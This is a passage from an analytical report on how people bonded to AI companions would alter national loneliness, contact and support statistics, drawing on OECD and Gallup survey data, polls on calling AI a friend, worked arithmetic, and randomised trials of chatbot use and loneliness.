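The main European figures on contact come from EU-SILC, an official household survey. Respondents say how often they get together with friends and with relatives from other households, and how often they contact them remotely. The answers run from "daily" to "never". Getting together means spending time in person, including just talking, but chance meetings don't count. Remote contact can be by telephone, letter, text or internet, but it should be a written or spoken conversation, so liking somebody's photograph doesn't count.

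That definition fits Colin's evenings almost perfectly. It excludes much of what people do on social media, but it would include a typed exchange with a chatbot if the chatbot were a friend. Colin contacts friends "never" on the strict reading and "daily" on the inclusive one. No other question moves his answer so easily from one end of the scale to the other. But he never gets together with friends on either reading, because the chatbot can't meet him in person.

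In-person contact was falling long before AI companions became popular. The OECD's *Trends in social connections* gives these averages for 21 European countries:

| Daily contact | 2006 | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends, in person | 21% | 16% | 12% |
| Relatives, in person | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| Friends, remotely | 24% | 26% | 28% |
| Relatives, remotely | 23% | 26% | 29% |

The fall was largest among the young. The OECD's *An overview of what social connections are, why they matter* reports that the share of people aged 16 to 24 who met friends daily fell from 53% in 2006 to 36% in 2022. They were the only age group whose daily remote contact with friends did not increase between 2015 and 2022. If many of them began to count chatbots as friends, their remote contact would appear to rise even if they were talking to no more people than before. The survey module runs every six years,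 so the next European figures should come from 2028.

The share of Europeans who felt lonely most or all of the time barely changed as meetings declined, at least over the short period with comparable data. It was 5.7% in 2018 and 5.8% in 2022. The share who never felt lonely fell from 59% to 51%, so less severe loneliness became more common, though the pandemic may explain part of that change. An AI-bonded population with few meetings and little loneliness would therefore extend a divergence between the two measures that was already visible in the headline figures.

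Loneliness is also only weakly related to contact and support among individuals. When the OECD counted people who had contact at least weekly instead of daily, loneliness still correlated at only −0.07 with meeting friends and −0.08 with contacting them remotely. In Gallup's data from all 38 OECD countries, feeling lonely correlated at −0.16 with feeling supported.

Contact with people other than friends and relatives would probably look fairly normal. In the Gallup data, 71% of people had interacted with colleagues or classmates in the past week, 85% with neighbours and 67% with strangers. Colin sees his colleagues every working day and talks to shopkeepers. But he phones his sister only once a month, so in most weeks he would be among the 5% who had no contact with friends or family living nearby. A survey that asked only whether he had spoken to anyone that week would not detect this lack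 of contact.

### What official statistics include

Few countries could build this whole picture from their own surveys. *Measuring social connectedness in OECD countries* (Mahoney, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed official surveys and found that countries often leave out loneliness and have not agreed on how to measure loneliness, support or the frequency of socialising. A country that asked about meetings but not loneliness would have only the results on which people bonded mainly to AI companions look worst.

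Even when surveys ask about loneliness, the answers may be missing or hard to compare. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, decided not to publish its 2022 loneliness figures because more than 40% of people in nine countries had left the question unanswered. The OECD used the data mainly for averages across countries and flagged the national figures that had high non-response. Two versions of the EU Loneliness Survey found loneliness rates of 8% and 15% in France. One used a random sample and the other a panel of volunteers, but they also differed in whether some people could answer by telephone. An effect of AI companions smaller than that gap could easily go unnoticed if a country changed its survey method at the same time.

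The World Health Organization uses a statistical model to estimate loneliness even in countries that collect no data on social connection. These estimates presumably rely on the assumption that people's circumstances affect loneliness in much the same way everywhere. That assumption would be less reliable if AI companions made people who live alone less lonely in some countries but not in others.

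The OECD's *Social infrastructure and digitalisation as drivers of (dis)connection* has one paragraph on conversation with chatbots, which it describes as a new type of digital communication. It notes that some people use chatbots as confidants or substitute therapists, and cites evidence that they may reduce loneliness as well as reasons for caution, including a trial in which heavy users were lonelier. The paragraph doesn't address whether a respondent should count a chatbot as a friend. The chapter also distinguishes active online communication, such as messaging and video calls, from passive browsing. Talking to a chatbot is active, but a survey that grouped it with messaging a friend would record it as contact between people.

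WHO's Commission on Social Connection lists robots and chatbots as aids to connection, but that doesn't establish how measures should count them. A health service can offer someone a chatbot as a treatment for loneliness without recording it as part of their social network. Whoever designs the Commission's planned global index will have to decide whether to count an AI as a social tie.

### The profile of an AI-bonded population

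If most people in a country lived like Colin, its scores would be good on feelings, mixed on support and poor on contact. Few people would say they were lonely or dissatisfied with their relationships. Many would count as having a confidant only on the inclusive reading, and practical help would depend on whether they had someone like Colin's sister. Meetings with friends would be rare on any reading.

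A rough calculation shows how much the choice of indicators matters. Suppose that 60 of every 100 adults live exactly like Colin and the other 40 match recent OECD averages. Among those 40, 6% are lonely most or all of the time, 10% have nobody to count on, 8% have no close friends and 5% never meet friends in person. These averages come from somewhat different sets of countries, so the calculation is only illustrative.

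| Share of adults who | Recent average | AI-bonded, strict reading | AI-bonded, inclusive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel lonely most or all of the time | 6% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Have nobody to count on | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Have no close friends | 8% | 63.2% | 3.2% |
| Never meet friends in person | 5% | 62% | 62% |
| Average of the first three | 8% | 23.2% | 3.2% |
| Average of all four | 7.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% |

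A government that published only loneliness and support figures could report that its population was doing much better than the OECD average. If it averaged those figures with the share of people who have no close friends, the result would depend on what respondents meant by "friend". The combined index would be almost three times as bad as the recent OECD average on the strict reading and less than half as bad on the inclusive one. If the index also included meetings, the country would look worse than average on both readings.

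The support figure is the least certain, because the example assumes that everyone like Colin has a sister they can rely on. If a quarter of them had no such relative, the share with nobody to count on would be 19% on the strict reading, nearly twice the recent average. On the inclusive reading, it could stay at 4% if they all felt they could count on their chatbots.

The result would also depend on the weights. An index that gave loneliness half the weight and divided the rest equally among the other three indicators would put the country at 12.7% on the inclusive reading instead of 17.9%. Its designers could defend that choice by saying that how people feel matters most, but that judgment would partly decide the result in advance.

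The OECD's *Executive summary* recommends monitoring both the quantity and the quality of social connections, which would at least show whether people meet. Averaging the measures into one number would hide that again. The inclusive average of 17.9% could equally describe a country where about 18% of people were lonely, had no support or friends, and never met anyone socially, while everyone else had none of these problems. That country would need to reach a minority cut off from almost everybody, whereas most people in the AI-bonded country would have a relative to call and a confidant they were happy with, but would never meet a friend.

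## Whether respondents count an AI as "someone", and what that does to national figures

In a country of people bonded mainly to AI companions, national loneliness and social-support figures would depend on how many respondents count an AI as "someone". Survey researchers usually study how respondents interpret a word through cognitive interviews, in which respondents think aloud while answering or explain afterwards what they took the word to include. Network studies can also help, because respondents list the people they confide in and then describe each one. No study of either kind seems to have tested how respondents treat AI companions. The available evidence is mostly from polls about AI use, which measure how often people call an AI a friend but not whether they would include it in a list of friends.

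### How a respondent decides who counts

Respondents asked whether there is someone they can turn to when worried have to decide what "someone" covers, think of candidates and judge whether any of them fits. Most do this in a few seconds without noticing that they have made a choice. Colin thinks of the last time he was worried, remembers telling the chatbot about his biopsy and says yes. Suppose that his colleague Marta lives exactly as he does, including the hour she spends typing to a chatbot every evening. She starts by going through the people she knows, finds nobody she would tell and says no. Both answers are honest, and they differ because Colin and Marta searched their memories in different ways.

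The wording can affect which approach respondents take. Colin will probably think of whatever fits a phrase such as "listens to my problems", but with a word such as "friends" he first has to decide what counts as one. Earlier questions also matter, because the chatbot will be fresh in his mind after ten questions about technology but perhaps not after ten about his family. He may also leave the chatbot out if he thinks the health ministry wants to know who would look after him. Some people who think of a chatbot as a friend would be embarrassed to tell an interviewer.

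The closest thing to a cognitive interview is a set of optional written comments in Elon University's *From the 2026 survey*, from people who had just said whether they considered AI a friend. Two of them described much the same help but disagreed about whether it amounts to friendship. One wrote that AI is like a friend because it understands, gives advice and helps with job applications. The other praised AI for always being ready to help but concluded that "it's not a relationship".

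Other comments show how a person might switch readings within one questionnaire. A user quoted in Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) enjoys having "someone" to chat with (the quotation marks are the user's) and adds, "I have no friends." That person might well answer one question by reporting someone to talk to and another by reporting no friends. We can't tell from these comments how common each reading is, since people who chose to write may have had stronger views than those who didn't.

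Longer interviews would probably reveal more. *Digital Companionship* (2025) followed a survey with interviews of 15 ChatGPT users and 15 Replika users, and the interviews brought out comparisons between human and chatbot relationships that the survey was not designed to capture. Thirty similar interviews about the standard loneliness and support items would be an inexpensive way to start filling the gap.

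### How often people call an AI a friend

The most detailed figures are in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), the tables for the same Elon University survey. In May 2026, the polling firm YouGov screened 4,031 American adult internet users online and found that 27% had used a system such as ChatGPT for a social or emotional purpose in the past six months. The 1,000 people in this group answered the full questionnaire, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points.

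The 27% includes a lot of casual use. Using AI for amusement was enough to qualify, and 66% of the group had done that. Only 20% of them had turned to AI for companionship when they felt lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users.

When asked "Do you consider AI to be a friend?", 31% of the group said yes, 53% said no and 15% said it was more complicated than that. Those who said yes make up about 8% of adult internet users. But the same people gave quite different answers when the wording changed.

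| What respondents said about AI | Share of social users |
|---|---|
| It has become "somewhat like a friend or confidante" | 17% |
| It is a friend | 31% |
| It "cares about my well-being" | 36% |
| Their interactions with it are "a kind of friendship" | 42% |
| It "gives me the support I need" | 59% |

The first figure is low partly because respondents had to choose one of three descriptions, and the other two called AI a tool. Only 17% chose the friend or confidante description, but 31% later called AI a friend, so at least 14% of respondents must have described it as a tool earlier in the same questionnaire. The two descriptions are compatible, but a survey that allowed only one would miss many of these friendships.

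The gap between 31% and 59% suggests that many people would count an AI in a question about support but not in one about friends. Verasight's *A third have told an AI something they haven't told the people*, a smaller poll of 353 American adults in September 2025, found a gap in the same direction. In that poll, 32% had told an AI something in the past month that they had not told people close to them, but only 11% had described an AI to others as a friend or partner. The 6.8-point margin of error is too small to explain that difference.

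People with few close relationships were the most likely to call AI a friend. Rainie and Husser report 44% among those with two or fewer, against 23% among those with six or more. This affects national figures because people with few human ties are also the most likely to answer questions about support differently depending on whether they count an AI as "someone". Among daily users, 46% called AI a friend, against 13% of people who used it a few times a year, so the figure for people as attached as Colin is probably well above 31%.

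Even the number of close relationships in this survey is ambiguous. The question gives friends and family as examples but doesn't limit the answer to humans, and it came after dozens of questions about AI, including the one about friendship. Some respondents may therefore have counted a chatbot. Only 3% said they had no close relationships. Separately, 56% agreed that they often go several days without much social interaction, but the questionnaire doesn't specify whether talking to a chatbot counts.

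### Young people in 16 countries

A Gallup survey gives a wider but less detailed picture. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online, and that 33% had used AI as a companion. The article also describes this group as having "had an AI companion", which sounds like a more lasting arrangement and would be a less accurate description of a teenager who tried one for a weekend.

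Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar figure from a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. The agreement is hard to interpret because the countries and wording differ.

About 93% of the young people in the Gallup survey had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% all used AI as a companion, they would account for only 7 of the 33 percentage points, so at least roughly four in five AI users also had a strong human friendship. For now, most young users are quite unlike people bonded mainly to AI.

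Gallup also asked users to rate the quality of their AI companionship. Almost half of the Australian users rated it highly, compared with 12% in Poland, and in most countries a medium rating was the most common. Gallup warns against comparing these ratings too closely with those for human friendships, because young people may expect different things from each. Australians and Poles may also differ in what they expect and in how willing they are to choose the top of any scale. The gap is therefore weak evidence that Australians have better AI companions, but a good reason to doubt that "companionship" means the same thing in both countries.

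### The arithmetic of reported support

The effect on a national figure can be worked out from three quantities. Let *h* be the share of people who have no human support, *a* the share of those people who have an AI companion, and *c* the share of those with a companion who count it when they answer. People with human support say they have support on either reading. Among the others, a share *ac* both have an AI companion and count it, so they say the same. The share of the whole population that reports having no support is therefore

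h(1 − ac).

Suppose that 60% of people in an AI-bonded country have no human support and 90% of those have an AI companion. If 31% of the people in this group with a companion count it as "someone", the reported share without support is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.31), or 43%. If 90% do, the reported share is 11%. The table shows the results in between, using some of the Elon percentages as possible values of *c*.

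| Share who count their AI (*c*) | Basis | Reported without support |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Everyone uses the strict reading | 60% |
| 17% | "Somewhat like a friend or confidante" | 51% |
| 31% | "A friend" | 43% |
| 42% | "A kind of friendship" | 37% |
| 59% | "Gives me the support I need" | 28% |
| 90% | Assumed | 11% |
| 100% | Everyone uses the inclusive reading | 6% |

Human ties are the same in every row. The figures are only illustrative, because calling an AI a friend in a poll about AI is different from counting it in a survey about support, and most of the Elon respondents also had human relationships. But the table shows that ordinary differences in wording could change the result by more than 20 points.

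The effect would be much smaller today. About 10% of people in OECD countries say they have nobody to count on. If 10% were the true share without human support, 27% of them used AI socially, and 31% of those users counted the AI as someone, the reported figure would be 9.2%. Even if 90% of those users counted it, the figure would be 7.6%. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier than others, so 27% may be too low for people without human support, but a government could reasonably treat the problem as minor for now. The problem grows with the number of people who lack human support and the share of them who have an AI companion.

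A statistician who knew *a* and *c* could calculate *h* by dividing the reported figure by 1 − *ac*. But the result is unreliable in a country where *a* and *c* are both high, which is where the correction is most needed. Suppose the survey reports 11.4% without support and *a* is 90%. If 90% count their companions, the true share without human support is 60%. If only 80% do, it is 41%, so a 10-point error in *c* produces a 19-point error in the estimate.

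### When the meaning of "friend" changes

When governments compare surveys over time, they assume that an unchanged question measures the same thing each year. If the meaning of "friend" or "someone" changes, the trend can be misleading and may even point in the wrong direction.

In a hypothetical country, the share of people without human support rises from 50% to 60% in ten years, while *a* stays at 90%. If the share who count their AI rises from 31% to 60% over the same period, the reported share without support falls from 36% to 28%. The national figure would improve even though a further tenth of the population lacked human support. The trend would be hard to interpret even for someone who thinks an AI can be a real friend, because a fall could come from more people having such friends or from more people being willing to call an AI a friend.

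The meaning of "friend" has already widened to include people known only through a screen. In Digital Wellness Lab's *Where Teens Find Belonging* (2025), half of American teenagers had "friends" they knew from online spaces and had never met, and 67% agreed that online friends were just as important as those they knew in person. The lab's *New Research* gives the sample as nearly 1,600 people aged 13 to 17. In 1980, someone answering a question about friends could hardly have included a person they had never met, except perhaps a pen pal.

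Older people seem slower to accept the wider meaning. *Our Online Lives and Loneliness* (2025), an American poll, found that 64% of people aged 18 to 28 thought their online relationships were as real and meaningful as those in person, compared with 27% of people over 60. The Elon survey found a similar gap for AI, with 39% of social users under 45 calling it a friend, compared with 17% of those aged 45 and over. A single survey can't show whether people will become stricter as they age. If they don't, *c* will rise as younger generations replace older ones. It could also rise faster, because at least one experiment has found that people come to see a warmer AI as more like a friend, and a company can quickly change its product's manner.

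The wording of a question can also change at the same time as its meaning to respondents. The journalist Hannah Nightingale reports a Gallup finding that 16% of Americans spent no time with friends in a typical week in 2025, double the share in 2004. The 2025 figures average the answers to two questions, one about time "with friends" and one about time with friends "in person". If Colin counted his chatbot as a friend, he would report about seven hours a week on the first question and none on the second. People like him would contribute an average of 3.5 hours, which matches neither his time with people nor his time with the chatbot.

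Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. Suppose two countries both have *h* at 60% and *a* at 90%, but 31% count their companions as "someone" in the first and 90% do in the second. The first would report almost four times as many people without support. Translation could produce part of such a gap. Translating "someone" as "a person" pushes respondents towards the strict reading, and a ranking of countries would then partly reflect the translators' choices.

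Different wordings can reverse the apparent effect of AI. In May 2026, the polling firm Verasight asked American adults how chatbots had affected their sense of "social connection" or "loneliness". *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* reports that 10% of 504 respondents said their sense of connection had improved and 16% said it had worsened. *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* reports that 10% of 496 respondents said their loneliness had improved and 5% said it had worsened. Perhaps respondents thought of other humans when they read "connection" and of a feeling when they read "loneliness".

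However, the two groups were not closely matched. In the first, 26% had never used a chatbot, compared with 40% in the second. Excluding those people doesn't remove the reversal. Among the remaining respondents, 14% reported better connection and 22% worse, while 17% reported that their loneliness had improved and 8% that it had worsened. The groups may also have differed in other ways.

### Specifying human beings

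The simplest remedy is to specify in the question that only humans count. A survey could ask, "Is there a human being, not an AI system, whom you could turn to if you were worried?" If every respondent followed that wording, *c* would be zero and the reported share would equal *h*.

Survey offices are right to be reluctant to change a question, because new wording can create an artificial jump in the figures. But keeping the old wording is also risky here. When almost nobody had an AI companion, *ac* was close to zero, and the old question measured human support without specifying it. If respondents came to count AIs as "someone", a new question that specified human beings would continue that series better than the old one.

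An office could measure the jump by giving the old wording to a random half of its sample and the new wording to the other half. If 43% lacked support on the old wording and 60% on the new one, the ratio would be about 0.72, so *ac* would be about 0.28. If a separate question showed that 90% of people without human support had an AI companion, *c* would be about 0.31. The office could repeat this every few years to see whether respondents were becoming more likely to count an AI as "someone". It would need to check that the two halves were alike, and the Verasight figures suggest this is worth doing.

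Limiting a question to human beings works less well when it is about feelings. Colin can say how many people he could turn to, but he can't report how lonely he would be without the chatbot. The Elon survey included a question about how people would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. Of the social users, 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Such answers may give a rough idea of dependence on AI, but people can easily misjudge how they would feel after a loss.

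A government that asked only about human support would know how many people lacked it, but not how many of them had found an AI companion they valued in its place.

### Asking about AI separately

Researchers can instead measure relationships with AI directly, as Banks tried to do with her machine companionship scale. She started with 54 possible statements and, after four experts reviewed them, gave 44 to the 467 people in her first sample. Each statement began with "My connection with" and the name the respondent had given for the companion, so nobody had to decide whether "someone" included it. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 7. Banks left out reverse-worded statements partly because feeling alone is not the opposite of being together, although standard loneliness scales tend to treat the two as opposites.

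She then used factor analysis, which groups statements whose answers rise and fall together. Twelve statements survived, in two groups:

| Factor | Statements | Typical content | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eudaimonic exchange | 7 | The connection is fulfilling, collaborative and "makes me better" | 5.32 |
| Connective coordination | 5 | It involves "mutual care", shared experience and being in each other's presence | 4.25 |

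Connective coordination seems closer to what Colin means by friendship. People who described their companion as a friend, partner, spouse or sibling averaged 4.90 on this measure, while those who described it as something like an assistant or collaborator averaged 3.18. The difference was smaller on eudaimonic exchange, 5.62 against 4.96. People can apparently find a chatbot useful and inspiring without feeling close to it.

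A second sample of 249 people supported the division into two factors, although one standard measure of fit was only adequate. The factors overlapped considerably, correlating at 0.70 in the first sample and 0.77 in the second.

Neither factor was reliably linked to loneliness. In the first sample, people who scored higher on eudaimonic exchange were slightly less lonely, but the two factors together explained less than 2% of the variation in loneliness. In the second sample there was no link. A survey office therefore can't infer from a low loneliness score that someone has a satisfying AI companion, or the other way round, and would have to measure both.

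Banks developed the scale with English speakers who already used AI socially, so it can't show how many people in a country have AI companions. It also defines companionship as positive, so a woman who spent every night with a chatbot and hated herself for it might score low despite being very attached. Its 12 statements are a lot for a survey that has room for only three on loneliness. A statistics office would probably need to identify users with a short question first, and could then give the scale to a smaller group.

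That first question would also need careful wording, because estimates of *a* vary with wording as much as estimates of *c* do. In the Elon survey, 27% of adult internet users would count as having an AI companion if any social or emotional use were enough, about 5% if only companionship when lonely counted, and about 2% if only romantic chat did.

A better design might ask respondents to list the people they confide in, without mentioning AI, and then to mark each entry as a human or an AI. Those who listed no AI could then be asked whether they have an AI companion. The unprompted list would show how respondents understood the question, and the follow-up would separate human from artificial support. The design would also identify respondents whose confidants are all characters on one app. It would take longer than a yes-or-no question, so a survey might include it only every few years.

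In the illustrative country, answers of this kind would show that 40% of people had human support, 54% had only an AI companion and 6% had neither. With the old question, the reported share without support could be anywhere from 6% to 60%. Separating the groups would let officials look for the 6% who had neither a person nor an AI to confide in, and see that more than half the country would lose its only support if its AI services shut down.

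## What experiments lasting minutes to weeks have done to the scores

Colin says he isn't lonely, but we can't tell from his answer whether the chatbot made the difference, since he may never have been very lonely. Randomised trials assign people by chance to talk to an AI or do something else, so any later gap in loneliness scores probably comes from the conversations. People in these trials usually felt less lonely straight after talking to an AI. The effect is much harder to find in scores taken after two to four weeks, and in the largest trial loneliness rose.

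### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

In April 2023, De Freitas and colleagues recruited people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks and assigned each of them one activity for 15 minutes. Some chatted with an AI, some chatted with another participant, some watched YouTube and some sat alone with their thoughts. Another group chatted with the AI after the researchers told them it was a person. Before and after the activity, everyone answered the three short-form UCLA questions about how they felt at that moment, using a 100-point scale.

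| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | −6.8 |
| AI presented as a person | 32 | 42.7 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | +4.9 |

The AI helped about as much as a human stranger did, although with around 50 people in each group the true effects could differ by several points. Its advantage over YouTube is less certain, because it was under four points and the drop among YouTube viewers narrowly missed statistical significance. Sitting alone for 15 minutes without a phone made people lonelier, so almost any activity would have seemed helpful by comparison. The largest drop in the table is the least reliable, because the researchers counted only the 37% of that group who believed they were talking to a human.

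Answering questions about loneliness beforehand could have led people to expect an improvement and then report one. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran a later experiment in which 713 people answered only after the conversation. Even without the earlier questions, people who had talked to an AI companion reported less loneliness (an average score of 25.6) than people who had used a chatbot that could only handle grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion (36.9).

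### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues think an AI companion relieves loneliness mainly by making people feel heard. By this they mean the sense that someone understands your thoughts and feelings and receives them with attention, empathy and respect. Colin would probably say he felt heard on the night he typed about his biopsy.

In one experiment, 1,381 people each used one of three chatbots, all running OpenAI's GPT-4. The companion, called Jessie, was caring and friendly. The assistant would discuss any topic but gave formal, unemotional answers. The third chatbot was limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. After 15 minutes, loneliness had fallen by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and had hardly changed with the limited chatbot.

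Participants also rated how far they had felt heard, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", and how well the chatbot had performed, for instance at keeping track of the conversation. The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For the companion and the assistant, it works like this:

1. People with the companion scored 70.6 on feeling heard and people with the assistant scored 24.9, a gap of about 46 points.
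2. Each extra point of feeling heard went with a further drop in loneliness of about 0.13 points, after allowing for which chatbot people had and how well they thought it performed.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 6.1 points, close to the companion's whole advantage of 6.6 points over the assistant.

Performance accounted for less than half as much.

The second step is weak because the experiment randomized which chatbot participants got, not whether they felt heard. Participants rated how heard they felt in the same few minutes as their second loneliness score, so someone who came away in a good mood may have answered both sets of questions generously. The companion also differed from the assistant in several ways, including having a name. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a caring manner relieves loneliness for a while, but weaker evidence that feeling heard is the reason.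 In the version published in 2026, De Freitas and colleagues narrow the alternatives somewhat by reporting that neither talking about oneself nor being distracted was enough to explain the effect.

### Seven days of relief

De Freitas and colleagues also followed people for a week. One group talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each conversation. A control group only answered the loneliness questions, once a day. In the companion group, 314 people completed all seven days, as did 362 in the control group.

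Each conversation lowered loneliness by an average of 5.9 points, from 36.6 to 30.7. The drop was largest on the first day and stayed about the same size after that. After their conversations, users scored about 5.5 points lower than the control group, who had no chatbot. Because the two gaps are almost equal, they imply that users were about as lonely as the control group before each conversation, and that most of the relief from one day's conversation had faded by the next day's.

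Loneliness also fell in the control group, by about 1.4 points a day, or 8.5 points over the six days between the first and last surveys. That is more than it fell after a typical conversation. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. Researchers who measured only AI users, at the start and end of a week, could easily have credited the AI with this decline.

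The researchers now describe the result more cautiously. Their 2024 working paper said the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", but the published abstract refers to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes them limiting the claim to momentary feelings, at least over a day and a week.

### A supportive chatbot against a random student

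Ruo-Ning Li and her colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether such relief accumulates over time. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year student, one texted a chatbot called Sam, and the third wrote a single sentence about their day. The students completed the UCLA scale before the study and again on day 15, so the final scores were not taken right after a chat.

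Li's team meant Sam to be close to an ideal friend. In an interview with Hepburn, *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li says they designed it to listen actively, acknowledge feelings and show enthusiasm for good news. It remembered what students had told it days earlier and wrote casually, with emojis. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, it ran on GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

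Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, and by about 2% among both those who texted Sam, a chatbot, and those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students who texted Sam reported less negative mood than the journal writers, but only those who texted a peer felt less isolated and more positive overall.

This result is some evidence against the idea that feeling heard is enough. Li's team used an AI model to rate about 2,000 of the daily conversations, and it rated Sam as more empathetic than the human partners. If receiving empathy were all that mattered, Sam should have helped the students more than the human partners did. The students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, so Li suggested that what was missing may be the chance to give care.

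A human partner could also become an actual friend. When the researchers kept the chat rooms open for an extra week, 33% of the human pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of the students with Sam and 3% of the journal writers. About a third of the pairs swapped contact details. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory and the students with Sam had no equivalent, which may explain some of the difference. She also notes that most students were not very lonely at the start, which left little room for any task to help them.

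### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a commercial companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The 155 who finished the study took the 20-item UCLA loneliness scale four times. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness at any point, or on a separate scale of social health.

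This doesn't rule out a modest benefit. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores are spread). The drops in De Freitas's studies were between 0.2 and 0.3 SD, so the comparison could have missed a lasting effect of that size.

Participants who attributed more humanlike qualities to Replika were more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their social health scores were no better. Asking people whether their AI companion has improved their social life could therefore suggest much more benefit than giving the same people a standard scale.

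Few participants seem to have become hooked on the companion. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the companion.

### Varying the warmth of the AI

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI's warmth affects the people who talk to it. They adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults, chosen to match the United Kingdom's population, to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether participants discussed emotional topics or politics, and whether the AI remembered earlier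 conversations.

Participants completed the eight-item UCLA scale and the six-item Lubben scale of contact with relatives and friends before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the two into one factor for social health. People with the warmer versions ended 0.04 SD higher on this factor than people with the colder ones (plausible range −0.02 to 0.10 SD), a difference that could easily be chance.

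Combining the scales could hide some changes. If warm AI made people feel less lonely but also led them to see less of their friends, the two effects would partly cancel out in the combined score. An AI companion also barely raises a person's Lubben score, even if they count it as a friend.

Attachment did change. On 100-point scales, people with the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, 10 points better understood and 14 points closer to seeing the AI as a friend than people with the colder versions. Most still thought of it as more of a tool than a friend. At the end of the month, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. People also found the warmer versions more engaging, but that lead shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

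A warmer AI might therefore lower the share of people who report no close friends without making anyone less lonely. But there is little sign that many participants counted the AI in their answers after four weeks. Colin's switch from the strict reading to the inclusive one lowers his average answer on the eight-item form by about 1.5 SD, based on the spread of scores in a comparable American trial. If one in ten people with the warmer versions had made the same switch, and nobody with the colder ones had, the warmer group's average on that form would have fallen by about 0.15 SD. That drop is larger than any in the plausible range, assuming the combined factor would have changed about as much as the loneliness scale.

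### Time and topic in the OpenAI and MIT trial

The American figures come from Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any topic of their choice. They measured loneliness on the same eight-item scale.

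Across all the groups, loneliness fell very slightly over the month, and so did socialising with other people. Everyone in the trial used an AI, so nobody can tell whether the AI caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as possible causes, and the drift in De Freitas's control group suggests that answering questionnaires repeatedly could be another.

People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the participants chose how long to talk. A woman whose boyfriend left her in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, and her data would look the same as if the extra talking had made her lonelier.

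The experiment assigned the type of conversation at random. For the same amount of use, people who talked about personal matters ended slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, and people who used either voice ended slightly less lonely than people who typed. The differences were small (coefficients of 0.04 or less), and the voices' advantage disappeared among heavier users.

### The largest trial

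For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group of adults in France to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Fortune (2026) gives the total as 12,365 people, about half of whom had the conversations. Those people became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group. They also reported more depressed feelings and became more isolated by an objective measure. Yet they rated the conversations as enjoyable.

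The trial had so many people that it could detect a small average harm that Guingrich and Graziano would have missed. The harm might come from the reflection rather than the AI itself, since thinking about one's personal life every day for a month at a researcher's request might make anyone more aware of what is missing. Two other trials fit this explanation. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness in Fang's study, and people who discussed emotional topics in Kirk's ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. Li's students are evidence against it, because they wrote about their day every evening without becoming lonelier, though writing one sentence is a very light form of reflection.

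### How relief can leave the score unchanged

People can feel less lonely after every conversation and still have the same loneliness score after a month, because the questions cover different stretches of time. De Freitas's participants reported whether they felt left out at that moment. People answering the usual UCLA questions report how often they feel left out, so they have to sum up many moments, most of them spent away from the chatbot.

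As a rough calculation, suppose a conversation lowers loneliness by 6 points out of 100 for two hours. For someone who is awake for 16 hours and has one conversation a day, that relief covers an eighth of the waking day and lowers their daily average by 0.75 points. Given the spread of scores in De Freitas's study, this is about 0.03 SD, too small for most of these trials to detect. The person could get real comfort every evening and still truthfully report feeling lonely as often as before.

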